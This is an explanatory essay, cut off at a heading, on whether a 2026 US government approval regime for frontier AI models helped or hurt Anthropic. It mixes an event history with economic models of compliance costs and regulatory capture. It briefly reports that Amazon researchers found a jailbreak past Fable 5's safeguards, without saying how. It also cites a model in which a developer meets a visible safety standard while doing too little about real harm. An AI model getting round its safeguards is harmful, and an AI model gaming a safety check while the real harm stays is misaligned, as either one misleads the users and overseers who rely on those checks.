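# Does an Approval Regime for Frontier AI Models Help or Hurt the Firm That Triggered It?

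## The question and the 2026 events behind it

In 2026 the United States government began reviewing the most capable artificial intelligence models before their public release. The reviews began after Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, announced in April that its new model Claude Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within three months the government had forced Anthropic to pull two models from the market and had asked its chief rival, OpenAI, to hold back the general launch of one of its own.

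It is not obvious whether Anthropic gained or lost by this. It looks like the company was harmed, since its products were the first that Washington took off the market, just after it had filed to sell shares to the public. But *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar until March, has accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means shaping rules so that they serve the regulated firms, or one of them, over the public. If Sacks is right, government review of new models is close to what Anthropic wanted.

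A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models available at the time, a definition close to the one in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). A model can therefore drop out of the category once better ones appear. An *approval regime* is any arrangement, legal or informal, under which a developer in practice needs a government's consent before releasing a model widely. The definition includes "in practice" because US officials deny that they license anything. The *trigger firm* is the developer whose model prompted the regime, and a *follower* is a rival that reaches the regulator later with a comparable model.

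*Compliance cost* means the money, staff time and delay that a rule imposes on a firm. Some of it is fixed, meaning it doesn't change with sales. For example, a team of engineers helping government testers costs a small developer about as much as a large one. The variable part grows with sales, like the cost of running a safety filter on every customer request.

### Three meanings of "advantage"

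People who argue over whether the regime helped Anthropic may have different comparisons in mind. They may be comparing Anthropic with its rivals under the regime, with how it would have fared without the regime, or with how it would have fared under the same regime if a rival's model had alarmed the government instead.

The answers can differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trigger firm and its one rival would each earn 10 if nobody reviewed their models. Under the regime, the trigger firm earns 8 and the rival earns 6, so the trigger firm is 2 ahead of its rival but earns 2 less than it would without review. Suppose it would have earned 9 if the rival's model had triggered the regime, because the rival would then have gone through the first and most chaotic review. Being the trigger therefore cost the firm 1, even though it still earns more than its rival.

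Which comparison matters depends on who is asking. A competitor complaining of unfair treatment will compare the 8 with the 6, while the trigger firm's shareholders will compare the 8 with the 10. A developer deciding whether to be the first to announce a dangerous capability should compare the 8 with the 9. Only the comparison with rivals can be observed directly. The other two require a judgment about events that didn't happen, so the cause of the regime matters a good deal.

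### From the Mythos announcement to the executive order

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Trump administration when it announced Mythos. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defense contractors from using its models on government contracts. No US business had received that label before, and Anthropic went to court over it.

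On April 7 the company announced a model called Mythos Preview and a program to restrict access to it, described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic said it had no plan to make the model generally available. Instead it gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. It also said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials.

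The government reacted quickly. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reported for the Associated Press that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risks. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, summarized press accounts that by May the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. Kahn called this a kind of ad hoc licensing that applied to a single model. Anthropic was therefore subject to something like an approval regime before any document described one.

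Officials had meanwhile drafted an executive order under which developers could submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on May 21. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all spoke with him in the hours before the ceremony, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), and he called off the signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross with reviving the draft. They shortened the review period to 30 days but changed little else of substance, and Trump signed the order on June 2.

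Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer then gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, and the two together choose "trusted partners" who get it early. The 30 days are counted back from the release to those other trusted partners, so the public launch could come later still, though press reports usually described the period as 30 days before public release. Another clause provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for releasing AI models.

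### The June 2026 order

One week later, on June 9, Anthropic launched two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model it offered to the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), and it came with filters to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of frontier models. He used Mythos as the "emblematic example" of the danger, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

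Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had been testing Fable 5 and found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

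Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ on how much warning and explanation Anthropic got. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without further details. A source close to the company also said Anthropic had notified the government several times of the June 9 launch and heard no objection. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) gives Sacks's version, in which officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and they acted reluctantly. Other officials told reporters that they had spent hours asking for cooperation. Both sides' accounts agree that officials wanted the models withdrawn and that Anthropic, believing the flaw to be minor, argued instead of complying.

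At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. This was the June 2026 order, an export-control directive separate from the president's executive order of June 2. It required Anthropic to get an individual license before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason.

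On its face, the letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic turned them off for everyone by about 10 p.m. because of the words "wherever located". US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The restriction therefore covered, for example, a French exchange student in Ohio, as well as Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

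Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks in passing that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since the shutdown made the order's effects visible to every American customer. But Reddie offers no evidence for it, and the practical explanation seems sufficient. A company might in time build a nationality check for some business customers, but it could hardly build one for a consumer product in one evening under threat of prosecution.

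Most of the public evidence on how serious the flaw was comes from Anthropic, which had every reason to play it down. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night. It later reported that in its own tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and Anthropic said every other model it tried could do that too. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was out of line with it, though it was Anthropic that had shown her the report.

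Officials have said less publicly. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. He told House members in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He added that no other department had to review it, and said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's model-testing office. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Based on the public evidence, the flaw looks minor and the case for a recall is unproven, but officials may have had grounds that they did not disclose. Semafor reported a suspicion within the government that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish the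 basis for it.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on June 15, but the first round of talks ended without a deal. On June 26 Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of named organizations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change both the license terms and the list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A second letter, on June 30, removed the license requirement for both models and ended the standoff. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) put its length at 18 days. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, but the wider group of Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, was still waiting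 for Mythos 5.

To get there, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it acknowledged that the filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant" allocation of computing power for government testing and research. All of these are compliance costs. The staff and computing power are mostly fixed costs, but the filter's burden grows with sales because it affects everyday use of the product.

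### Why analysts call it licensing

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately notify a particular company of a new license requirement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) identified it as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

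It is doubtful that the order was lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release", because a deemed export happens when someone releases technology to a foreigner. A Fable 5 user types a question and reads a reply, but never sees the model's code or its *weights*, the learned numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. But programmers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules still exempt finished programs from the deemed-export provision.

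Lutnick had also cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries, but he applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. None of this helped Anthropic, which had to obey the letter the night it came.

Early readers of the executive order tended to accept its disclaimer. CSIS, for example, titled its commentary *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. A contributor to Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created mandatory preclearance without a statute. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, read the order differently. It argued that the order ruled out an "FDA for AI" but still created something a mandatory system would need, a government test for deciding when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

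The June 2026 order moved opinion toward that last view. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government before release. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Since June 12, it had been unclear whether Washington was singling out Anthropic or making policy for the whole industry. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concluded from OpenAI's wait that the policy was industry-wide. Commentators with quite different politics made the same diagnosis, in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and at the Center for American Progress.

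Officials say the process is voluntary. On the day Trump signed the executive order, the White House posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds that the administration is not in the business of picking winners and losers. Kessler's July testimony casts doubt on whether the process is voluntary. A congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that any company tempted to skip the executive order's process now knows that.

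A voluntary process with that threat behind it meets the definition of an approval regime, but it lacks much of what a licensing statute would normally provide. The administration has kept the framework it completed in August secret. The executive order gives developers no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer that waits longer than 30 days has no claim under it.

### How far Mythos was the cause

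The executive order doesn't mention Mythos or Anthropic, and the fact sheet refers only to growing AI capabilities and new cyber risks. The case that Mythos prompted the order rests on timing and on what people near the process said. O'Brien reported that plans for the directive followed the April announcement. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it had worked with the government on the approach for ten weeks, which puts the start around April 21, two weeks after it announced Glasswing. The official who spoke to Axios in June said other models posed no comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

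There were pressures for government review besides Mythos. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been volunteering unreleased models for government testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. WIRED's sources said officials were worried about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well as Mythos. The officials had some reason to worry, since GPT-5.5 performed almost as well as Mythos in OpenAI's own tests and those of Britain's AI Security Institute, which Kahn cites. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed a letter demanding that the government test and approve powerful models. In a poll that month by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 79 percent of Republican voters favored testing before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested an approval system like the one for drugs, and Wiles publicly rebuked the idea. But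 the letter, the poll and Hassett's remark all came after Mythos and may partly have resulted from it.

Mythos most likely affected only the timing of the regime, since GPT-5.5 was so close behind that another model would probably have triggered one before long. The realistic alternative to the regime of June 2026 is therefore a similar regime somewhat later, and Anthropic's loss looks smaller compared with that than with permanent freedom from review. A rival, most obviously OpenAI, could also plausibly have been the trigger firm.

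The June 2026 order had narrower causes, some of them specific to Anthropic. The Glasswing list had already strained trust between the company and the administration. The administration had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when asked. Even so, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Sacks denied that the order was linked to the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

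Some observers blame the company's own publicity. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," the security researcher Peter Girnus said in a post that Kahn quoted on the night of the shutdown. The government's decisions in the spring give this view some support. It let OpenAI widen access to GPT-5.5 with less scrutiny than it gave Mythos, although the two models were nearly equal in capability. But the feud could explain that difference as well as Anthropic's warnings could, and so could Mythos coming first and being a little stronger. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. If the feud was decisive, much of what Anthropic lost in June is weak evidence about trigger firms in general. If Anthropic's warnings were decisive, the next developer with a dangerous model has a reason to keep quiet about it.

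## Theory: when costs imposed on everyone help one firm

A rule that burdens a company can still raise its profits by keeping new competitors out or by costing existing competitors more than it costs the company. Sacks's charge that Anthropic pursued regulatory capture makes commercial sense only if at least one of these effects was likely.

### Keeping new firms out

The classic argument about new competitors comes from the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He held that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that the rules operate "primarily for its benefit". He considered rules that plainly hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, to be exceptions.

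Stigler argued that an industry with political power would prefer control over entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it. He therefore expected every industry with enough influence to seek such control. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had allowed no new trunk lines since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell steadily while the freight they hauled grew immensely, even though more than 5,000 applications for new certificates came in each year.

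Stigler also saw limits to what an industry can get from the state. Small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. He reported that under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. Official procedures also take time. Federal reviews raised the price of natural gas sold across state lines to 5 to 6 percent above that of gas sold within a state. Finally, some industries can't control their substitutes, just as a bus company can't stop people from sharing cars.

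Later economists found the theory too broad. According to a 2021 retrospective in ProMarket, industries have opposed new regulation too often to ignore, and the strong version of capture theory soon gave way to accounts in which many interests compete and bargain. The events of May 2026 fit the later view better, since Musk and Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop AI, spoke with Trump before he called off the signing.

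Stigler's argument also gives no reason to expect the trigger firm to pull ahead of its established rivals. A barrier to entry protects every firm already in the market, so it would shelter OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic.

### Raising rivals' costs

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman looked at the single firm instead of the industry and compared two ways it can attack competitors. A firm that sells at a loss to bankrupt its rivals pays now for gains that may never come. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if none of them goes bankrupt, because rivals with higher costs produce less, and the firm can then charge more or sell more.

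"Raising Rivals' Costs" lists government rules among the methods a firm can use to put its competitors at a disadvantage. A mandatory product standard may shut out rivals while costing almost nothing to a firm that already meets it. The paper also cites Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage contract in mining. The contract set the same wages for all firms but hurt the small, labor-intensive ones more than the large, mechanized ones.

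The formal model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. The dominant firm serves the demand the fringe leaves. When the small competitors' costs rise, they supply less at any given price, so the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

How much the price rises depends on how customers respond to higher prices. If a one-dollar price increase would reduce total purchases by as many units as it would add to the fringe's output, the price rises by half of any increase in the fringe's marginal cost. In that case, the dominant firm gains only if its own average cost rises by less than half as much as the fringe's marginal cost. If customers would leave at the slightest price increase, the dominant firm can't gain.

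Frontier AI has a handful of large developers, each big enough to affect the price, so a different textbook model fits it better than the one with a single giant and tiny competitors.

### A market with a few large firms

Suppose N firms sell the same product, and each chooses its output while taking the others' output as given. Economists call this Cournot competition. The price is a − Q, where Q is the total quantity sold and a is the lowest price at which nobody would buy. Each firm has a constant cost per unit, c1 for firm 1, c2 for firm 2 and so on.

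Firm 1's profit is its margin times its sales, or (a − Q − c1) × q1. Selling one more unit earns it the margin on that unit but lowers the price of all the units it already sells by 1. It therefore stops expanding when its margin equals q1, and every other firm does the same. Each firm's sales thus equal the price minus its own unit cost. Adding these up across the N firms, and using the fact that Q is also a minus the price, gives a price of (a + the sum of all unit costs) / (N + 1). Subtracting c1 from that price gives firm 1's sales:

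q1 = (a − N·c1 + sum of rivals' costs) / (N + 1)

Since firm 1's margin equals its sales, its profit is q1 squared.

Now suppose a rule raises each firm's unit cost. Firm 1's sales change by the sum of its rivals' added costs minus N times its own, all divided by N + 1. So as long as every firm keeps selling, firm 1 gains only if its rivals' added costs total more than N times its own. With two firms, the rival's added cost must be more than twice firm 1's. With five firms, the rivals' average added cost must be more than 1.25 times firm 1's.

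An equal cost increase always hurts the firms in this model because they can't pass all of it on to buyers. With two firms, the price rises by only two-thirds of the increase.

Two firms with a − c = 12 each sell 4 units and earn 16 before any rule applies. The table shows how three rules would affect them.

| Added unit cost, firm 1 | Added unit cost, rival | Firm 1's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
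| None | None | 16 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 12.25 | 12.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 18.8 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 13.4 | 7.1 |

In the last row, firm 1 earns nearly twice as much as its rival but is still worse off than it would be with no rule. Evidence that Anthropic did better than OpenAI would therefore not show that Anthropic profited from the approval regime.

If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only firms in the market, Anthropic would gain from variable costs like that of Fable 5's new filter only if OpenAI's added cost per unit were more than twice Anthropic's.

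These results depend partly on the straight-line demand curve. In *Effects of Cost Changes on Oligopolists' Profits*, Kimmel (1992) showed that in Cournot markets with constant unit costs, a cost increase for everyone can benefit some or even all firms. Whether a firm benefits depends on market shares, the number of firms and how the demand curve bends. For example, suppose there are three equal firms, and a 1 percent price increase always reduces purchases by about half a percent. Each firm's margin then stays at two-thirds of the price. If everyone's unit costs rise by 10 percent, the price also rises by 10 percent, sales fall by a little under 5 percent, and profits rise by almost 5 percent. Salop and Scheffman noted a similar possibility for industries protected by entry barriers.

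This would require AI customers who hardly respond to price. Some businesses that have built their products around one model may be like that for a while. But many customers can switch to an older or cheaper model, so a cost increase for every firm seems unlikely to benefit the industry as a whole.

### Fixed costs and exit

When a rule adds only a fixed cost, firms that stay in the market sell the same amounts at the same price but earn less profit. A fixed cost can therefore raise a firm's profit only by driving a competitor out or keeping one from entering.

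If a third firm with a unit cost 2 higher than the others' joins the example, the two strong firms earn 12.25 each and the weak one earns 2.25. If the weak firm left, the strong ones would each earn 16 again.

Suppose the government now charges every firm the same fixed amount to stay in business. If the charge is above 2.25, the weak firm does better to quit. Each strong firm then earns 16 minus the charge, which is more than the 12.25 it earned before as long as the charge is below 3.75. A charge of 3 removes the weak firm and leaves each strong firm with 13. A charge of 2 removes nobody and makes every firm 2 poorer, while a charge of 5 removes the weak firm but leaves each strong firm with only 11.

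If all three firms are equal, each earns 9. A charge on every firm must exceed 9 to push one of them out. Each survivor then gains 7 from losing a competitor but pays a charge of more than 9, so it earns less than 7.

A charge above 16 would leave room for only one firm, which would be better off than before if the charge were below 27. But equal firms cannot know in advance which of them will survive. With a one-in-three chance of surviving, each would have an expected profit of less than 7, compared with the 9 it earned before. So no uniform fixed charge would raise expected profit for three equal firms that start without fixed costs.

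The result can change if the firms already have fixed costs. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, proved that in most standard models a firm can profit from a uniform increase in fixed costs, even if all firms are identical, provided that it stays in the market and the increase is just enough to exclude one competitor. Suppose each of the three equal firms already pays 4, leaving it with a profit of 5. An increase of 5 brings the fixed cost to 9, so three firms can no longer make a profit. If one leaves, the other two each earn 16 − 9 = 7, up from 5. In this example, the remaining firms gain if the existing fixed cost is above 2.

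Frontier developers have large fixed costs. Korinek and Vipra (2024) consider these costs a main reason so few companies make foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier training run at about $1.5 billion in 2026 and projects $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030.

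Only costs that a firm could avoid by leaving the market affect its decision to stay or leave. The money a developer has spent on its current model is gone either way, but it can still avoid the cost of the next training run. The wages of a team that helps government testers are small compared with that cost. They could change the decision only for a developer that was already close to giving up on frontier models, or for a newcomer unsure whether to enter.

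Hviid and Olczak assume that one firm deliberately raises everyone's fixed costs. Its rivals reason that no firm would do this and then quit, so they expect it to stay, and one of them leaves instead. That expectation makes it easier to exclude a competitor. In the two-firm example, a lone seller would produce 6 units and earn 36, and a rival facing those 6 units could make at most 9 before fixed costs. If the rival expects the first firm to stay and produce 6 units, the first firm could therefore profit from the same charge on both firms, as long as it is between 9 and 20.

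This reasoning fits a firm that lobbies for a costly regime better than one that triggers it by accident. When a new cost catches a firm by surprise, its rivals learn nothing about whether it plans to stay. Anthropic arguably did both, since the June 2026 order surprised it but its chief executive had called for mandatory outside testing two days earlier.

Hviid and Olczak warn regulators that firms may support a rule that appears to be against their own interests because it would reduce the number of their competitors. This warning is a reason to check who would bear the costs of Amodei's proposal, but it isn't evidence about his motives, because a developer that sincerely feared its own technology would propose the same thing.

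### How well the assumptions fit AI

The quantity model may understate how hard AI developers compete on price. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of what developers charge for using their models, found that technology drove price declines before May 2024 and competition drove them afterwards. It also found that a standard index of market concentration, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. That drop is roughly equivalent to going from two equal firms to five.

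In the quantity model, having more competitors makes it easier for a firm to gain from a rule but leaves it with less to gain. With five firms, the average rival's burden must be 1.25 times the firm's own for the firm to gain, compared with double when there are two firms. But with a − c = 12, each of five equal firms earns a profit of 4, compared with 16 for each of two.

If two developers sold identical products and competed only on price, the conditions for one to gain from higher costs would be much looser. With equal costs, neither would make a profit. If a rule then added 2 to firm 1's unit cost and 3 to its rival's, firm 1 could price just below its rival's new cost, take the whole market and earn about 9. In the table, the same rule made firm 1 worse off. Real AI markets probably lie somewhere between these cases, because models differ and developers can't serve unlimited numbers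 of customers.

#### Scarce computing capacity

A shortage of chips can reverse the result. A firm benefits from its rival's higher unit cost only because the rival responds by selling less. If each firm has enough computing capacity for only 3 units, each sells 3 and earns 18 before the rule. Suppose the rule then adds 1 to firm 1's unit cost and 3 to its rival's, the combination that raised firm 1's profit in the table. The rival still does best by selling all 3 units, so the price doesn't change and firm 1's profit falls to 15.

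Taking a product off the market is different, because it cuts supply directly. If the government shut down the rival completely, the price would rise and firm 1 would earn 27 from the same 3 units. When computing capacity is short, a developer gains much more from a rival's suspension than from a rival's filters or paperwork.

The scarcity of inputs also weakens Stigler's argument. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that frontier development takes computing power, energy, data and talent on a scale smaller competitors can't readily match. If those shortages already keep most newcomers out, an approval regime adds little protection for incumbents.

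#### Models that are not interchangeable

The basic model also assumes that customers don't care whose product they buy. If they do care, firm 1's price can be written as a − q1 − g·q2, where g is 1 for identical products and 0 for unrelated ones. Solving the two-firm model as before shows that firm 1 gains only if its rival's added cost exceeds 2/g times its own. If g is one-half, the rival's added cost must be more than four times firm 1's.

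The longer a company builds on one AI model, the harder it is to replace that model with another. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which companies that build applications learn how to adapt one developer's AI model, and much of that knowledge is useless with another's. Extra costs for OpenAI would therefore probably help Anthropic most with customers who are just choosing a supplier, and least with companies that have spent a year building on OpenAI's models.

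#### Rivals the regulator cannot reach

The most serious problem is that some competitors may bear no cost. In the earlier example of three equal firms, each earning 9, suppose the third is beyond the regulator's reach. The rule adds 1 to firm 1's unit cost and 3 to its regulated rival's. Firm 1's profit stays at 9, the regulated rival's falls to 1, and the outsider's rises to 16. Firm 1 gained from this rule when there were only two firms in the market, but here only the outsider gains.

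AI has several candidates for the outsider's role. One is the developer of an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run it and its developer can't withdraw it. Some governments deliberately exempt such models. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act offers legal exemptions for "open-source" models without settling what the term means.

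Foreign developers are another candidate. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2024), in *AI Regulation*, expect differences between national rules to encourage regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move activities to countries whose rules suit them best. They see some pressure toward international harmonization, but also strong national interests against it.

How much these outsiders matter depends on how close they are to the frontier. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* estimates that bringing an open model up to the previous frontier costs tens of millions of dollars, about a fortieth of the price of a frontier run, and that this cost is falling. Customers who need the best model can't easily switch to one of these, but a developer that raised its prices to cover compliance costs would risk losing customers with routine work.

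### Recent models of AI markets

Economists have started to build formal models of the AI industry, but most of these models have a single developer at the top of the supply chain. Economists can use them to study how a cost affects that developer and the businesses that use its AI model, but not which of several developers gains.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models businesses that build on a developer's technology and compete with one another on price and quality. In the model, stronger competition on quality always raises the developer's profits, but stronger competition on price can lower them.

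*Power Couple?* (2026) includes two developers, which choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. They respond more strongly to energy costs than a single developer would, partly because each can recover its investment from only part of the market. Energy is a variable cost that all developers bear, so a regulatory cost that grew with use might similarly discourage competing developers from investing in better models, regardless of which one gained an advantage.

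*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose AI developer and a specialist that adapts its technology, both of which must meet minimum levels of safety investment. According to PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*, the study found that strong, well-placed rules can leave both parties better off, even after they pay for the extra safety.

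The developer and the specialist are partners who share revenue, so this doesn't carry over directly to Anthropic and OpenAI, but it does suggest a benefit that models of pure cost leave out. In the quantity model, adding a cost of 1.5 per unit for every firm does no harm if customers will also pay 1.5 more per unit for products that have passed a review. An approval regime could therefore help all the reviewed developers if customers valued the approval enough. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one reason they might. Businesses that use AI models bear safety-related costs of their own, so a provider can charge them more for access to a safer model. However, customers might pay more for approved products that are not actually safer. In the model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), a developer meets the visible standard and may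 then do too little to reduce actual harm. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that their model has only one developer.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) studies how a developer might disadvantage businesses that depend on its models, and leaves competition among developers and differences between rivals to future work. Xu and colleagues include an established developer and a cheaper entrant, but their main results concern prices and openness. The older textbook models are still more useful for analyzing how shared compliance costs affect competing frontier developers.

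Compliance costs may shrink. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to perform many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. If every developer can automate this work, firms will have smaller cost differences to exploit. A developer whose own models do the work best might have an advantage for a time. Automation would do much less to shorten the weeks a finished model spends waiting for officials, which can depend on the developer's place in the queue.

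## Theory: the costs and benefits of reaching the regulator first

A new approval regime reaches firms one at a time, whereas the cost models assume that a rule applies to every firm at once. The trigger firm goes first, before officials have decided what to test, how long to take or what counts as a pass. Later firms can then use those decisions without doing the work that produced them.

### The effective lead

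Suppose the trigger firm finishes its model some months before its follower does. That gap is its original lead. Each firm can release its model only after its own review, so the time between the two releases, or *effective lead*, is:

effective lead = original lead + follower's review time − trigger firm's review time

If the trigger firm starts with a 4-month lead and its review takes 3 months while the follower's takes 2, its effective lead is 3 months. The lead falls to zero if the trigger firm's review takes 4 months longer than the follower's, and if the gap is any larger, the follower reaches the market first. If both reviews take equally long, the lead stays at 4 months, however slow they are.

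Both firms still lose selling time, though. In the earlier two-firm example, a lone seller earned 36 and each of two sellers earned 16. Treat those as monthly profits, and suppose newer models make both products worthless 12 months after the trigger firm finishes its own. With an original lead of 4 months, the profits are:

| Trigger firm's review (months) | Follower's review (months) | Effective lead (months) | Trigger firm's profit | Follower's profit |
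|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4 | 272 | 128 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 224 | 80 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 204 | 96 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 280 | 64 |

In the last row, the trigger firm earns more than it would without any review. Each month of its own review costs it 36, because it loses a month of selling alone. Each month of the follower's review earns the trigger firm an extra 20, the difference between selling alone and sharing the market. So the trigger firm gains from the regime only if the follower's review takes more than 1.8 times as long as its own.

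That ratio depends on how much a firm earns while it is the only one selling at the frontier. If customers could fall back on older models, it might earn only 24 a month instead of 36, and the follower's review would then have to take more than three times as long.

### Why the trigger firm may wait longer

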